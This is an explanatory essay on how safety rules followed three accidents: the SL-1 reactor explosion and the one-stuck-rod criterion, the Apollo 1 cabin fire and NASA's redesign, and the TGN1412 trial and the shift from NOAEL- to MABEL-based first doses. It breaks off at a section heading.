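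The criterion is named for a different fault, in which a rod sticks as the rods drop into the core during an emergency shutdown, or scram. The others must be able to stop the reaction without it. A stuck rod and a rod that somebody has pulled out leave the same gap in the core, so a reactor that can tolerate one fault can also tolerate the other, as long as only one rod is missing.

### A reactor in poor condition

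SL-1 was in poor condition by the end of 1960, and the people running it knew about many of its problems. Argonne had loaded extra uranium so that the plant could run for three years with little attention. It offset the extra uranium with boron, which absorbs neutrons and is used up as the fuel is. The designers had planned to mix the boron into the fuel, but to get the fuel sooner they settled for thin strips of aluminium and boron welded to the sides of the fuel assemblies.

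Inspectors noticed in 1959 that the strips were bowing, and in August 1960 they found large pieces missing. The central assemblies had become extremely hard to pull out by hand, and pulling them made more material flake off. A formal report on the problem recommended ending the inspections and continuing to run the reactor. By a rough estimate, 18% of the boron had been lost. In November the staff put cadmium strips into two of the spare rod channels to restore some of the lost margin. According to one calculation, if all the boron had disappeared, the cold core would have been 3.2% above criticality with all five rods inserted.

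The control rods were sticking too. On 20 December the plant superintendent ordered each shift to run them through their full travel to keep them moving, but two days later he suspended the exercise during a special power run. When the crew shut the reactor down on 23 December, only two of the five rods dropped cleanly. Two did not move and one stuck after falling half an inch, so the crew had to drive them in with the motors. Operators had seen similar or worse behaviour before. The one-stuck-rod criterion would not have covered this failure, since it allows for the loss of one rod and three had failed to drop.

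The board's findings suggest that SL-1's design was unsound even without these faults. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's investigators, the reactor could have gone critical on the central rod alone at any time since it first started up. Its initial margin was only about 3.5 to 4%, less than the estimated worth of the central rod, so even a new SL-1 would have failed the criterion. The loss of boron still mattered, because with a larger margin the same lift might have been too short or too slow to cause an explosion.

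### The board declines to recommend

The board judged that a prudent operator would not have kept running the reactor in this state without a thorough review. It placed immediate responsibility on the contractor and said the Commission's Idaho office and reactor development division shared that responsibility to the extent that their performance had contributed. It absolved the military crew as a group.

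It describes poor supervision. Combustion Engineering had been revising the operating procedures since 1959 but had never finished a set that fully satisfied the Commission. Its project manager spent about half his time in Connecticut. The military crews worked nights without a civilian supervisor because officials wanted to learn how soldiers would run such a plant alone. Visiting staff from the Idaho office did not inspect the plant's nuclear safety. The Commission's headquarters knew about the lost boron, though not as a serious problem, and apparently did not know about the sticking rods.

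In a letter to the Commission's general manager, the board listed changes that might have prevented the accident. A mechanical stop could have limited how far or how fast anyone could lift the central rod. The instructions could have explained the danger, whereas the training procedure gave only the mechanical steps. The crew might have had some warning if the neutron instruments had been on and audible in the reactor room. That last suggestion is doubtful, because a man who lifted the rod in one fast movement would have had only a fraction of a second to hear anything.

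The board thought it "inappropriate" to make specific recommendations on any of these points and suggested that the Commission's staff develop them. Its reticence is understandable, since it had not yet seen inside the reactor and admitted that it might never learn the cause. But it was already established that the reactor could go critical on one rod, whatever had caused the accident, so the board could have recommended in May against allowing this.

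### From a survey to a regulation

The Commission had started to act before the board reported. It surveyed the operators of the country's 47 licensed reactors about their shutdown procedures and control equipment. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, the Commission then changed some of the licences to limit how those reactors could run. It also ordered the managers of its own reactors to review their shutdown margins and to allow maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors. The licence changes were lasting, but each applied to one reactor.

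Commissioner Robert Wilson (not the Los Alamos physicist) stated the general rule to Congress at hearings on 12–15 June 1961. In Idaho National Laboratory's paraphrase, he said that reactors would from then on be designed so that moving only one control rod could not make them go critical. The hearings came a little over five months after the explosion and thirteen months before General Electric finished its investigation. Wilson also wanted independent groups to appraise every reactor the Commission owned or licensed.

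Regulation took much longer. The Commission issued draft General Design Criteria for nuclear power plants for public comment in November 1965 and a revised draft in July 1967. The 1967 draft contained the rule in full, requiring the shutdown margin to exceed the worth of the most effective control rod when fully withdrawn. In February 1971, ten years after the accident, the Commission adopted the final criteria as an appendix to its licensing regulations.

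The final text is less exact than the draft. Criteria 26 and 27 require designers to allow an appropriate margin for stuck rods, but do not specify one rod or the strongest one. The regulators' current definition of shutdown margin still includes the precise version. The regulation alone therefore makes the rule look late and rather vague, although Wilson had stated it clearly in 1961.

Practice in Idaho changed sooner. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a supervisor at another reactor on the site remembered two-page procedures growing into thick books after SL-1. The longer procedures were meant to change how crews behaved, while Wilson's rule was meant to protect a crew that had not followed procedure.

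### The same mistake at Argonne in 1952

Nine years before Wilson spoke, a crew at Argonne's site in Lemont, Illinois, was comparing newly made control rods in ZPR-1, a low-power assembly for testing reactor cores. The normal procedure for changing a rod was to insert all the control rods and drain the water. Without water to slow the neutrons, the core could not sustain a chain reaction. The crew had followed this procedure when it replaced the standard central rod with the first test rod.

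On 2 June 1952 the group filled the assembly with water, withdrew one of the other rods until it went critical, took measurements and put that rod back. Four people then walked into the room to change the test rod while the water was still in the core. The group leader climbed onto the platform and pulled the test rod with his right hand. When it had risen about a foot, he saw a bluish glow and a large bubble in the middle of the assembly and heard a muffled explosion. He let go, and the rod fell back into place.

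Argonne National Laboratory's *Technical Review of ZPR-I Accidental Transient* puts the energy released at about one kilowatt-hour (3.6 megajoules), roughly a thirty-sixth of the SL-1 burst. The ZPR-I accident ruined the fuel but killed nobody. The Trinity Atomic Web Site's transcript gives doses from 12 to 190 rem. Other accounts give 9 to 136 rep, probably because the rem, unlike the rep, gives extra weight to more damaging radiation, such as neutrons.

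The ZPR-1 accident was a close precursor of the one at SL-1. In both cases, one person pulled the central rod by hand while the other rods were in the core and the water was in place. Four people survived the ZPR-1 accident, which exposed the flaw, and their laboratory was assigned to design SL-1 about three years later.

Argonne may have drawn a narrower lesson from ZPR-1, that the crew had broken a sound procedure and should have drained the water. That remedy did not carry over to SL-1, where the instructions required the crew to raise the water level before removing the drives, presumably because water shields people from a core that has been running at power. The designers had given up the protection that ZPR-1's procedure provided without adding enough margin to keep the reactor shut down with the central rod withdrawn.

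They also had reason to know how violent the result could be. In 1954, Argonne deliberately destroyed BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor of the same type, by ejecting one control rod. The test released almost exactly as much energy as the SL-1 accident later did. But a machine ejected the rod, so a designer could have treated the test as a case of mechanical failure without considering that a man could raise a rod with a lifting tool.

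In a chapter on reactor accidents in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964), T. J. Thompson wrote that most people believed SL-1 was the first accident in which someone had withdrawn a rod by hand, but that it was the third on record. He criticized the profession, attributing the repetition partly to the fact that "no one has bothered to set down the lesson".

A table later in the chapter appears to contradict him, because it lists four accidents, including SL-1:

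- the Los Alamos "water boiler" in December 1949
- ZPR-1 in June 1952
- the Canadian NRX reactor in December 1952
- SL-1 in January 1961

The difference comes from the heading, which covers rods withdrawn "manually or by abnormal means" and so includes NRX, where compressed air raised the rods after an operator opened the wrong valves. In the other three accidents someone lifted rods by hand, and SL-1 is the third of these.

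Of the two earlier accidents, only the one at ZPR-1 was a direct precursor to the one-stuck-rod criterion, which was stated nine years after that first warning. The other accident happened at the water boiler, a small research reactor, when its operator set off a burst by lifting two rods at once. That reactor already met the criterion, which doesn't protect against a person pulling two rods.

Thompson's complaint about the missing lesson is fair, though Argonne's technical review did describe the accident, estimate the doses and summarise the early medical findings. A reader could learn from such a report what had happened at ZPR-1, but not what to require of the next reactor. Thompson tries to do better with a table that sorts accidents by cause, and it shows another repeated mistake. SL-1 appears again under "Instruments off", together with the water boiler and accidents in Yugoslavia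 in 1958 and France in 1960.

### Did the accident create the rule?

The water boiler suggests that the idea behind the criterion was in use before 1961, and so does the Commission's response to its survey. The Commission changed some of the licences, which would have been a surprisingly mild remedy if the 47 licensed reactors had generally been able to go critical on one rod. Many of them probably met the criterion already, although a reactor can do so by chance, simply because it has many rods of similar strength.

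But the rule did not bind designers. In February 1958 the Commission's hazards staff and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, both reviewed and approved SL-1's design and proposed operation. Every SL-1 core, including the first, failed the criterion. Either the reviewers did not check the central rod on its own, or they checked it and relied on the crew never to lift it far. Either way, they cannot have been applying a firm requirement that a reactor stay shut down with its strongest rod out.

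Some engineers probably already designed for a missing rod, while others relied on procedures. The SL-1 accident discredited the second approach and gave the Commission a reason to require every designer to take a precaution that Argonne could have adopted after 1952.

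## What did NASA change after the Apollo 1 fire, and how long did it take?

On 27 January 1967, six years after the SL-1 explosion, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the first crewed flight of Apollo, NASA's programme to land people on the Moon. They were in a spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), 2 psi above the outside pressure. At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. It spread along nylon netting and Velcro strips, and about 15 seconds later the rising pressure burst the cabin. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not move it against that pressure, and even without a fire they needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches, and by then all three men had died of asphyxiation. The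 cabin atmosphere was probably lethal within 25 seconds of the first call, according to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* (Apollo 204 was the mission's official number).

### Earlier oxygen fires

Oxygen fires had hurt people before the Apollo 1 fire, some of them in NASA research. In 1962 an instrument panel caught fire in a space-cabin simulator in San Antonio, and the fumes overcame two men, according to Time. The same year, four naval officers suffered second-degree burns when a lighting fixture short-circuited in an oxygen-filled chamber in Philadelphia. They were near the end of a 14-day NASA experiment on breathing pure oxygen, according to the Saint Louis Science Center's *Astronomy Fact of the Day* (2020).

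More fires followed at Air Force, Navy and contractor sites. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* lists three at the AiResearch company in California between 1964 and 1966. These are probably the fires that *The Apollo 1 Fire* (Campbell, 2017) says occurred during unmanned tests of Apollo life-support equipment. NASA could not have learned from the worst early case, because the Soviet government hid it until 1986. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961.

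Specialists had also warned of the danger in writing. Roth (1964) reviewed research on fire and blast hazards for NASA in *Space-cabin atmospheres*, and warned that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen, even some sold as flameproof. That year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the Apollo command module, wrote that pure oxygen "presents a fire hazard which is especially great on the launching pad". In September 1966, Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston, about fires on the ground.

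Before the fire, some people had considered how flammable materials and pressurised oxygen raised the danger on the ground, but they had not stopped the test. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the Review Board, was too generous when he later testified that nobody had seriously considered this danger. Source notes published by NASA list an August 1966 memorandum comparing the fire hazard in nearly pure oxygen at 21 and 14.7 psi. The notes also show that Shea answered Paige on 5 December, less than eight weeks before the fire, and enclosed a programme for controlling non-metallic materials.

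One reason is that NASA attributed the earlier fires to test equipment and procedures that no spacecraft would use. Its officials gave senators this explanation on 7 February 1967 for three fires, all in simulators. Anyone who asked what had started each fire could find and correct a different fault every time. It was more useful to ask why the fires spread so fast, because the cause was always the oxygen.

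NASA's experience had also been reassuring. It had filled its cabins with oxygen at about 15 psi before every crewed launch since 1960, and Borman told the Senate, in testimony published by NASA, that the agency had over 3,000 hours of experience. The Apollo 1 spacecraft had spent six and a quarter hours full of pressurised oxygen in a test chamber, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. But thousands of hours without a spark in the wrong place show only that such sparks are rare, not how quickly a fire would grow after one. Kurt Debus, who ran the launch centre, admitted that his staff had considered a fire but had "no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire and its speed".

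In 1965 Shea and his colleagues concluded that pure oxygen was safer, simpler and lighter than a gas mixture, provided that they kept flammable materials out of the cabin. Most of the studies behind this decision dealt with fire in flight (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979, *Chariots for Apollo*). In space the cabin would hold oxygen at only 5 psi, and a crew in spacesuits could put out a fire by letting the oxygen escape.

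NASA's rules for classifying tests made matters worse. The agency routinely treated a test as hazardous if it involved a fuelled rocket, explosives, high-pressure tanks or an altitude chamber. Testing the cabin therefore counted as hazardous in the chamber but not on the launch pad, even though the cabin held the same gas at much the same pressure. No fire or medical team stood by on 27 January. The crew had asked to practise an emergency exit at the end of the rehearsal, but this was to prepare for a later test with a fuelled rocket.

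The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) records only one explanation from NASA for this failure. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and officials believed they had removed every source of ignition. The committee blamed overconfidence after a long run of successes. That seems right, but the belief about ignition also let engineers justify other choices, including a slow hatch and no fire extinguisher.

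### An investigation without a culprit

On 1 February, five days after the fire, the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston ordered its contractors to stop all tests that put people in concentrated oxygen. A fire in an Air Force oxygen chamber in San Antonio had killed two airmen the day before. The order covered spacecraft, chambers and spacesuits, but unmanned tests could continue, and the centre's director could grant waivers for urgent work. According to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, the centre called the halt a precaution and warned contractors not to draw conclusions about the cause. On 3 February, NASA postponed crewed flights indefinitely.

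By then NASA had appointed a Review Board of eight people, six of them its own employees. Critics doubted that NASA could investigate itself fairly. The Senate committee later judged the board objective, citing its harsh findings about NASA's management. Those findings are reasonable but not conclusive evidence of objectivity. About 1,500 people supported the inquiry. Technicians removed more than a thousand items from the burnt spacecraft, practising each removal first on a nearly identical one.

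The board never identified a single source of ignition. Its best guess was an electric arc near the floor to Grissom's left, where a power cable passed under the edge of a small metal door. The fire had destroyed both the cable and the edge of the door, so nobody could prove it. A brief power disturbance about ten seconds before the first call was consistent with an arc.

The board therefore listed the conditions that had made a small fault deadly. The cabin was sealed and full of pressurised oxygen, with combustible material spread throughout. Its wiring and plumbing were easy to damage, and the plumbing carried a flammable, corrosive coolant. Neither the crew's means of escape nor the plans for rescue were adequate.

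Investigators did not find one bad wire that NASA might have replaced before resuming testing, and the inquiry showed that better wiring could not be enough. Engineers had chosen Teflon insulation because it resists fire, but metal edges can easily rub through it. Circuit breakers act too slowly to prevent an arc, and in tests with oxygen at 16.5 psi, sparks ignited material several inches away. The later Apollo spacecraft had about 15 miles of wiring, and no inspector could guarantee that all of it was sound.

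On 27 February George Mueller, who headed NASA's crewed flight programme, told the Senate that the agency would keep trying to prevent ignition but would now assume that it could happen. It would also try to stop a fire from spreading and to protect the crew. Each safeguard has a weakness that another can cover. A quick-opening hatch helps the crew escape on the ground but not in space. Fire-resistant materials slow a fire but can still give off fumes, and breathing masks protect against fumes but not for long against flames.

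### Less to burn and a faster way out

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968) ranks the control of combustible material above every other improvement. According to Brooks and colleagues, engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials. They replaced nylon cloth with Teflon, fibreglass or Beta fibre, a glass-based material that does not burn. They also replaced the netting that had carried the flames with aluminium covers, and most plastic knobs and switches with metal ones.

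Choosing better materials was only part of the job. North American and NASA had mainly tested materials one at a time, but a strip that burns slowly on a laboratory bench may ignite its neighbour in a crowded cabin. The board had closely reproduced the fire's timing and pressure by burning a full-scale mock-up, and it recommended the same kind of test for the redesigned cabin. Designers also left gaps between the remaining combustibles so that a fire would run out of fuel.

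To reduce the chance of ignition, North American enclosed the cabin's wire runs in aluminium and wrapped power wires in Teflon to separate them from others in the same bundle. It added some circuit breakers and lowered the capacity of others so that they would cut off an overloaded wire sooner. During the fire, aluminium oxygen pipes had burst and their soldered joints had melted, which fed the flames. Stainless steel pipes replaced the high-pressure oxygen pipes. NASA kept the same coolant, but metal sleeves were added to cover the exposed soldered joints that remained in the coolant system.

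The new hatch was a single door that opened outwards. The direction mattered as much as how fast it opened, because higher pressure inside a cabin holds an inward-opening hatch shut. Each psi above the outside pressure adds 144 pounds of force per square foot. When the Apollo 1 cabin burst, at 29 psi or more, the pressure was holding the inner hatch shut with over 2,000 pounds per square foot. The same pressure pushes an outward-opening hatch open once someone releases the latches.

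NASA had rejected a quick hatch for the first Apollo spacecraft because one might open by accident in space. It had reason to worry, since the hatch on Grissom's own Mercury capsule had opened unexpectedly after splashdown in 1961. Designers addressed the risk with a latch and seal like those on the two-man Gemini spacecraft. NASA's *Safety*, a description of the modified command module, gives opening times of under seven seconds for the crew and about ten for people outside. The Apollo 1 cabin burst 15 seconds after the first call, so such a hatch might have given the crew a chance to escape, though three men in spacesuits would still have had to climb out past a fire.

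NASA also added equipment for fires in which the crew could not leave the cabin. Three masks with their own oxygen supply would protect the astronauts from carbon monoxide, which had killed the Apollo 1 crew even though their burns were survivable. The cabin also carried a fire extinguisher and had ports through which an astronaut could spray behind the panels. Engineers in Houston looked for an automatic fire detector too, but reported in April 1968 that no available device met their requirements.

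### Thirteen months to change the air

The most obvious change, ending the use of pressurised oxygen before launch, took longest to settle. The board recommended it in its preliminary recommendations of 25 February 1967, but its final report was more cautious, asking for full-scale fire tests and more study of mixed gases. In January 1968 the Senate committee still said NASA would use air on the launch pad if tests showed a need for it.

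But a cabin gas that is safe on the ground can be dangerous during the climb to space. Apollo's light structure depended on a low cabin pressure in flight, so the cabin had to lose most of its gas after launch. If pressure drops quickly, nitrogen dissolved in the blood can form bubbles and cause the bends. And if the cabin starts with ordinary air, too little oxygen remains to breathe once the pressure has fallen, because the available oxygen is roughly its share of the gas multiplied by the total pressure.

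| Cabin gas | Total pressure (psi) | Oxygen pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air at sea level | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Pure oxygen in the Apollo 1 test | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 60% oxygen, 40% nitrogen on the pad | 16 | 9.6 |
| The 60/40 mixture at flight pressure | 5 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary air at flight pressure | 5 | 1.1 |
| Pure oxygen in flight | 5 | 5.0 |

The 60/40 mixture would therefore still be breathable at flight pressure, with almost as much oxygen as air at sea level. The astronauts breathed pure oxygen inside their suits before launch, which cleared nitrogen from their blood. In flight, the spacecraft slowly replaced the cabin mixture with oxygen. *Worries and Watchdogs* points out that this arrangement required no structural changes.

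On the pad, the mixture contained nearly twice as much oxygen as the cabin would in flight, so engineers had to find out whether the nitrogen, which does not burn and absorbs some of the heat, would restrain a fire enough. A Flammability Board set up in September 1967 directed tests of several mixtures in a full-size cabin and completed 38 by 7 January 1968, according to American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade*. A second series concentrated on the 60/40 oxygen-nitrogen mixture, in which fires behaved much like those in pure oxygen at 6 psi, about the pressure in flight.

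The Flammability Board recommended the mixture on 4 March 1968, and a senior review board accepted it three days later. NASA Administrator James Webb confirmed the decision on 12 March. NASA (2018) dates the public announcement to 14 March. The agency sent written instructions to the space centres on 2 April. Two fire specialists from the original investigation then reviewed the results and called the mixture a reasonable compromise.

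NASA could have stopped using pressurised oxygen on the ground in early 1967, but it did not yet have a replacement that would be safe during the climb. Nobody flew in the meantime, so no crew launched in the old atmosphere during the wait. The rule also stayed narrow, with Houston recommending in April 1968 that the lunar module keep pure oxygen at launch because nobody would be aboard on the pad, few circuits would be live and inert nitrogen would surround it.

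### Changes already planned

Apollo 1 was a Block I spacecraft, an early version meant for Earth orbit. North American was already building Block II, the version for the Moon, and after the fire NASA decided to fly crews only in Block II. Some improvements in the first crewed Apollo flight therefore did not result from the fire.

A list that NASA gave Congress in May 1967, reproduced by Apollo Explorer, separates changes to the oxygen and cooling system planned before the fire from those proposed after it. Before the fire, engineers had planned larger radiators, a second cooling loop and a new layout that moved pumps and the coolant reservoir. Afterward they proposed steel oxygen pipes, armour for soldered joints, breathing masks, less flammable materials and the option of air in the cabin at launch. The earlier changes mostly made the spacecraft more reliable on a long trip, while most of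 the later ones dealt directly with fire. One exception was the complete sealing of electrical equipment and harnesses, already included in Block II, which would have kept leaking coolant off them.

The new hatch was only partly a result of the fire. Astronauts had already asked for one, and North American planned to introduce it in later spacecraft. According to American Spacecraft, the astronauts wanted it mainly for spacewalks and for getting out after a flight. The fire made it an urgent requirement, because crews had to be able to escape within seconds. North American counted the single-piece hatch among the changes that resulted from the accident and agreed not to charge NASA for it.

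NASA could respond faster because Block II was already under construction, so it could modify that spacecraft instead of starting another. By June 1967, George Low, Shea's successor, had reported that engineers had identified the changes related to the fire.

### Rules that outlasted the spacecraft

Several of the changes were procedural and could apply to later work, whereas a new hatch or steel pipe protected only the spacecraft that carried it. NASA classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, which would have required emergency preparations at the pad on 27 January, the day of the fire. It also made emergency training compulsory for test support staff and set up flight safety offices independent of the people running the programme. In its 1968 authorization act for NASA, Congress directed the agency to appoint an outside panel to advise on hazards and safety standards.

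Low also created a board to control changes to the spacecraft, and he had the final say on every change. North American had issued 623 engineering orders for Apollo 1 after delivering it, and NASA had distributed 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the fire. The late revisions left staff too little time to learn the procedure, though they did not cause the fire.

| Step | Date | Time since the fire |
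|---|---|---|
| Houston halts crewed oxygen tests | 1 February 1967 | 5 days |
| NASA publishes preliminary recommendations | 25 February 1967 | 4 weeks |
| Review Board submits its report | 5 April 1967 | 10 weeks |
| NASA announces the 60/40 mixture | 14 March 1968 | 13½ months |
| New hatch first flies, without a crew | 4 April 1968 | 14 months |
| Apollo 7 carries the first Apollo crew | 11 October 1968 | 20½ months |

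### Cost and delay

NASA kept underestimating how long the redesign would take. In May 1967 Mueller expected the first crewed flight in about March 1968, but officials later moved the date to May and then to the summer. The flight had originally been scheduled for February 1967. By January 1968 the Senate committee expected it to be 17 or 18 months late, and said it did not fault NASA for putting safety before the schedule. The actual delay was nearly 20 months.

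The committee also compared NASA's cost estimates for the whole Apollo programme, which rose from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967. The increase of $472 million, or about 2%, came mostly from spreading the rocket launches over a longer period. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history reproduced online by Apollo Explorer, records that Mueller gave Congress a different figure in 1969, $410 million in direct costs, mainly for modifying the spacecraft. The two figures are similar, but their stated causes differ, so neither is a precise cost for the safety changes.

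The Moon landing slipped less than the first crewed flight did. Before the fire, NASA's schedule allowed for a landing by the end of 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. The pause gave engineers time to work on the lunar module and the Saturn V rocket, which both had problems. Brooks and colleagues note that the lunar module was already behind schedule before the fire, and that fireproofing it added three to four months.

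## How did the TGN1412 trial change first doses in humans?

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA burned full-size mock-ups of its cabin before it launched another crew. Drug companies have no equally faithful model of the human body, so they test a new drug on animals and human cells, then pick a small dose for the first volunteers. TeGenero, a German company spun out of the University of Würzburg, first gave its drug TGN1412 to people on 13 March 2006. By the next morning, all six men who had received it were in intensive care.

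TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a protein made to bind to one particular molecule. It bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs signals through both CD28 and a separate receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 with almost no help from the other receptor. In rats, similar antibodies had mainly caused regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, to multiply. TeGenero hoped to use this effect against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body.

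### Six doses in an hour

Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, carried out the test in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Eight healthy men took part. Six received 0.1 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight and two received salt water as a placebo. Staff started a new infusion every ten minutes from 8:00 to 9:10, and each lasted three to six minutes.

The hospital doctors who treated the men reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion in five of the six, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Fever, vomiting and falling blood pressure came next. After twelve hours one man could no longer get enough oxygen, and doctors put him on a ventilator. They moved the other five to intensive care four hours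 later because they feared the same decline. The men's lungs and kidneys were failing and their blood was not clotting properly. Their immune cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins they use to signal to one another. Four of the men left intensive care within a week and the other two after 11 and 21 days.

The sixth man received the drug at 9:00, an hour after the first. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, writes that the first man was already ill by then. That is possible, but he could have been ill for only about ten minutes, because the treating doctors' figures show no headache sooner than 50 minutes after a dose. A two-hour wait after the first dose would probably have spared the other five men, because all six had symptoms within two hours of their doses. Blood tests would not have given a warning in time, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples eight hours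 after the infusions.

According to the volunteers' information sheet, dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons" (quoted in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies*, 2007). The ten-minute gaps were not meant to give staff time to watch for reactions.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

In TeGenero's tests, macaques tolerated up to 50 mg/kg well, 500 times the dose it gave the men. Macaques were a reasonable choice because TGN1412 binds to their CD28 as tightly as to human CD28, and only weakly to rodent CD28. Some critics suspected at first that the receptor differed slightly between macaques and humans. Attarwala repeats a claim that up to 4% of the relevant region differs.

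In humans, the receptor CD28 is carried by effector memory T cells, which remain after earlier infections and release cytokines when activated. These cells lose CD28 in cynomolgus macaques, as Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) explain, so in the macaques TGN1412 had nothing to bind to on the type of cell that made the men ill. Richard Stebbings's group published this finding in 2010, four years after the trial.

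Ordinary laboratory tests on human blood cells were misleading too, because the cells release no cytokines when TGN1412 is just added to the liquid around them. In 2007 *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, by Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues, reported that the cells released strikingly more when the antibody was first fixed to a surface. In 2011 researchers in Würzburg worked out why the simpler test had failed. T cells in body tissue receive a faint background signal from the cells they touch, but they lose it while circulating in the blood. Keeping them packed tightly together in a dish for two days restores their ability to respond. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of this kind of drug, reports that the science took six years to work out.

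European regulators had a guideline in force three years before anyone could explain why TeGenero's monkey tests had failed to predict the drug's effects in humans. They could write it without that explanation because it dealt with what to do when animal tests may be misleading, whatever the reason.

### Two ways to set a first dose

In the older method of choosing a first dose, researchers find the NOAEL, the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor of at least ten. They can instead use the drug's intended action to estimate the MABEL, the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect in humans, and begin there or below. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for a British industry task force, Sims asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think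 is safe when they could start with the lowest they think is active. She works through both methods for TGN1412.

The NOAEL in macaques was 50 mg/kg. The usual conversion between species, based on body surface area, gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. A tenfold safety factor lowers this to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero used a factor of 160 and arrived at 0.1 mg/kg, which must have looked very cautious.

The MABEL calculation asks what share of the CD28 receptors the drug would occupy. For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg. Spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar (nM, a measure of the number of molecules per litre). The strength of the binding is expressed as a dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration of free drug at which half the receptors are occupied. For TGN1412 and CD28, K is 1.88 nM. If C is the drug's concentration, the occupied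 share is roughly

C / (C + K) = 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 91%.

Sims gets 90% because she also allows for drug that has already bound. The first dose anyone received was therefore enough to occupy nearly all of the target.

For a drug that switches CD28 on, Sims suggests that a first dose should occupy less than 10% of the receptors. A dose of 0.001 mg/kg gives a concentration of 0.187 nM, which would occupy about 9% by the same formula. She checks this dose against an experiment with the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived TGN1412. The lowest concentration that made human T cells multiply in a dish was 0.1 micrograms per millilitre, equivalent to about 0.003 mg/kg in a man. That figure is less certain, because nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength.

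| Basis for the dose | mg per kg | For a 70 kg man |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL in macaques | 50 | 3,500 mg |
| Human equivalent of the NOAEL | 16 | 1,120 mg |
| With a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 | 112 mg |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 | 7 mg |
| MABEL from cells in a dish | about 0.003 | 0.25 mg |
| MABEL from 10% occupancy | about 0.001 | 0.07 mg |

The standard NOAEL method allowed a dose 1,600 times as high as the lower MABEL estimate. TeGenero chose a much lower dose as an extra precaution, but it was still 100 times as high as that estimate. Attarwala lists the MABEL approach among the considerations behind the 0.1 mg/kg dose. That is hard to believe, because the dose occupies 90% of the target, and the MABEL is meant to be the lowest dose with any effect.

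The NOAEL method failed because a safety factor can only correct for a difference in sensitivity of roughly the expected size. The macaques' memory cells lacked the drug's target, so the 50 mg/kg figure could not predict how those cells would respond in humans. Receptor occupancy depends on human receptors and how tightly the drug binds to them, and researchers can estimate it without triggering a cell response. This was an advantage with TGN1412 because the usual blood-cell test would have shown no cytokine release.

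MABEL has weaknesses too. Researchers must decide how much receptor occupancy counts as an effect, and the answer varies with the drug. A first dose that occupies 90% of the receptors may be acceptable if the drug only blocks them. Sims warns that no simple formula exists and that researchers have to judge each case. A low first dose also only postpones the danger, because later volunteers receive more until the drug starts to work. With some drugs, the response rises so steeply that one ordinary dose increase could take a group from no effect to a severe one.

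### Warnings before the trial

Doctors already knew that antibodies could cause a dangerous release of cytokines. It had happened in a small number of patients treated with rituximab, muromonab-CD3 and alemtuzumab, according to Attarwala. TeGenero's brochure for investigators mentioned the possibility. Some cytokine levels had risen moderately in the macaques, though the animals showed no signs of illness.

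The people who approved the trial had also been told of the risk in writing. An immunologist replied to the ethics committee on TeGenero's headed paper that the risk of a cytokine reaction was "considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded". The committee did not ask how staff would treat such a reaction or why eight men would receive infusions within two hours. The British regulator's medical assessor did not question the intervals between infusions either, and described the balance of benefit and risk as favourable, which is odd because healthy volunteers could gain nothing medically from the drug.

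More general advice was also available. In a November 2005 report, the Academy of Medical Sciences warned that most monoclonal antibodies are so specific to their human targets that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several of the regulator's staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity. A textbook published the same year recommended leaving enough time between dosing one volunteer and the next.

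Investigators could have acted on these warnings. Spacing out the doses required no new science and would have added a few hours. The occupancy calculation needs only the drug's binding strength and rough figures for plasma volume and the amount of receptor. American regulators had already told companies, in guidance from July 2005, to adjust the first dose in light of the dose at which a drug becomes active. Nobody could have known that macaques lacked the receptor on one type of cell, but investigators could have lowered the dose or waited after the first man without knowing that.

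An older trial, of the hepatitis B drug fialuridine, is a less useful precursor. The American National Institutes of Health tested the drug in the 1990s after animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. Five patients died, mostly from liver damage that first became apparent in the thirteenth week. The trial showed that animal tests can miss a lethal effect, but a rule drawn from it would have concerned long courses of treatment rather than a wait of a few hours between patients, which would not have saved anyone.

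### From suspension to guideline

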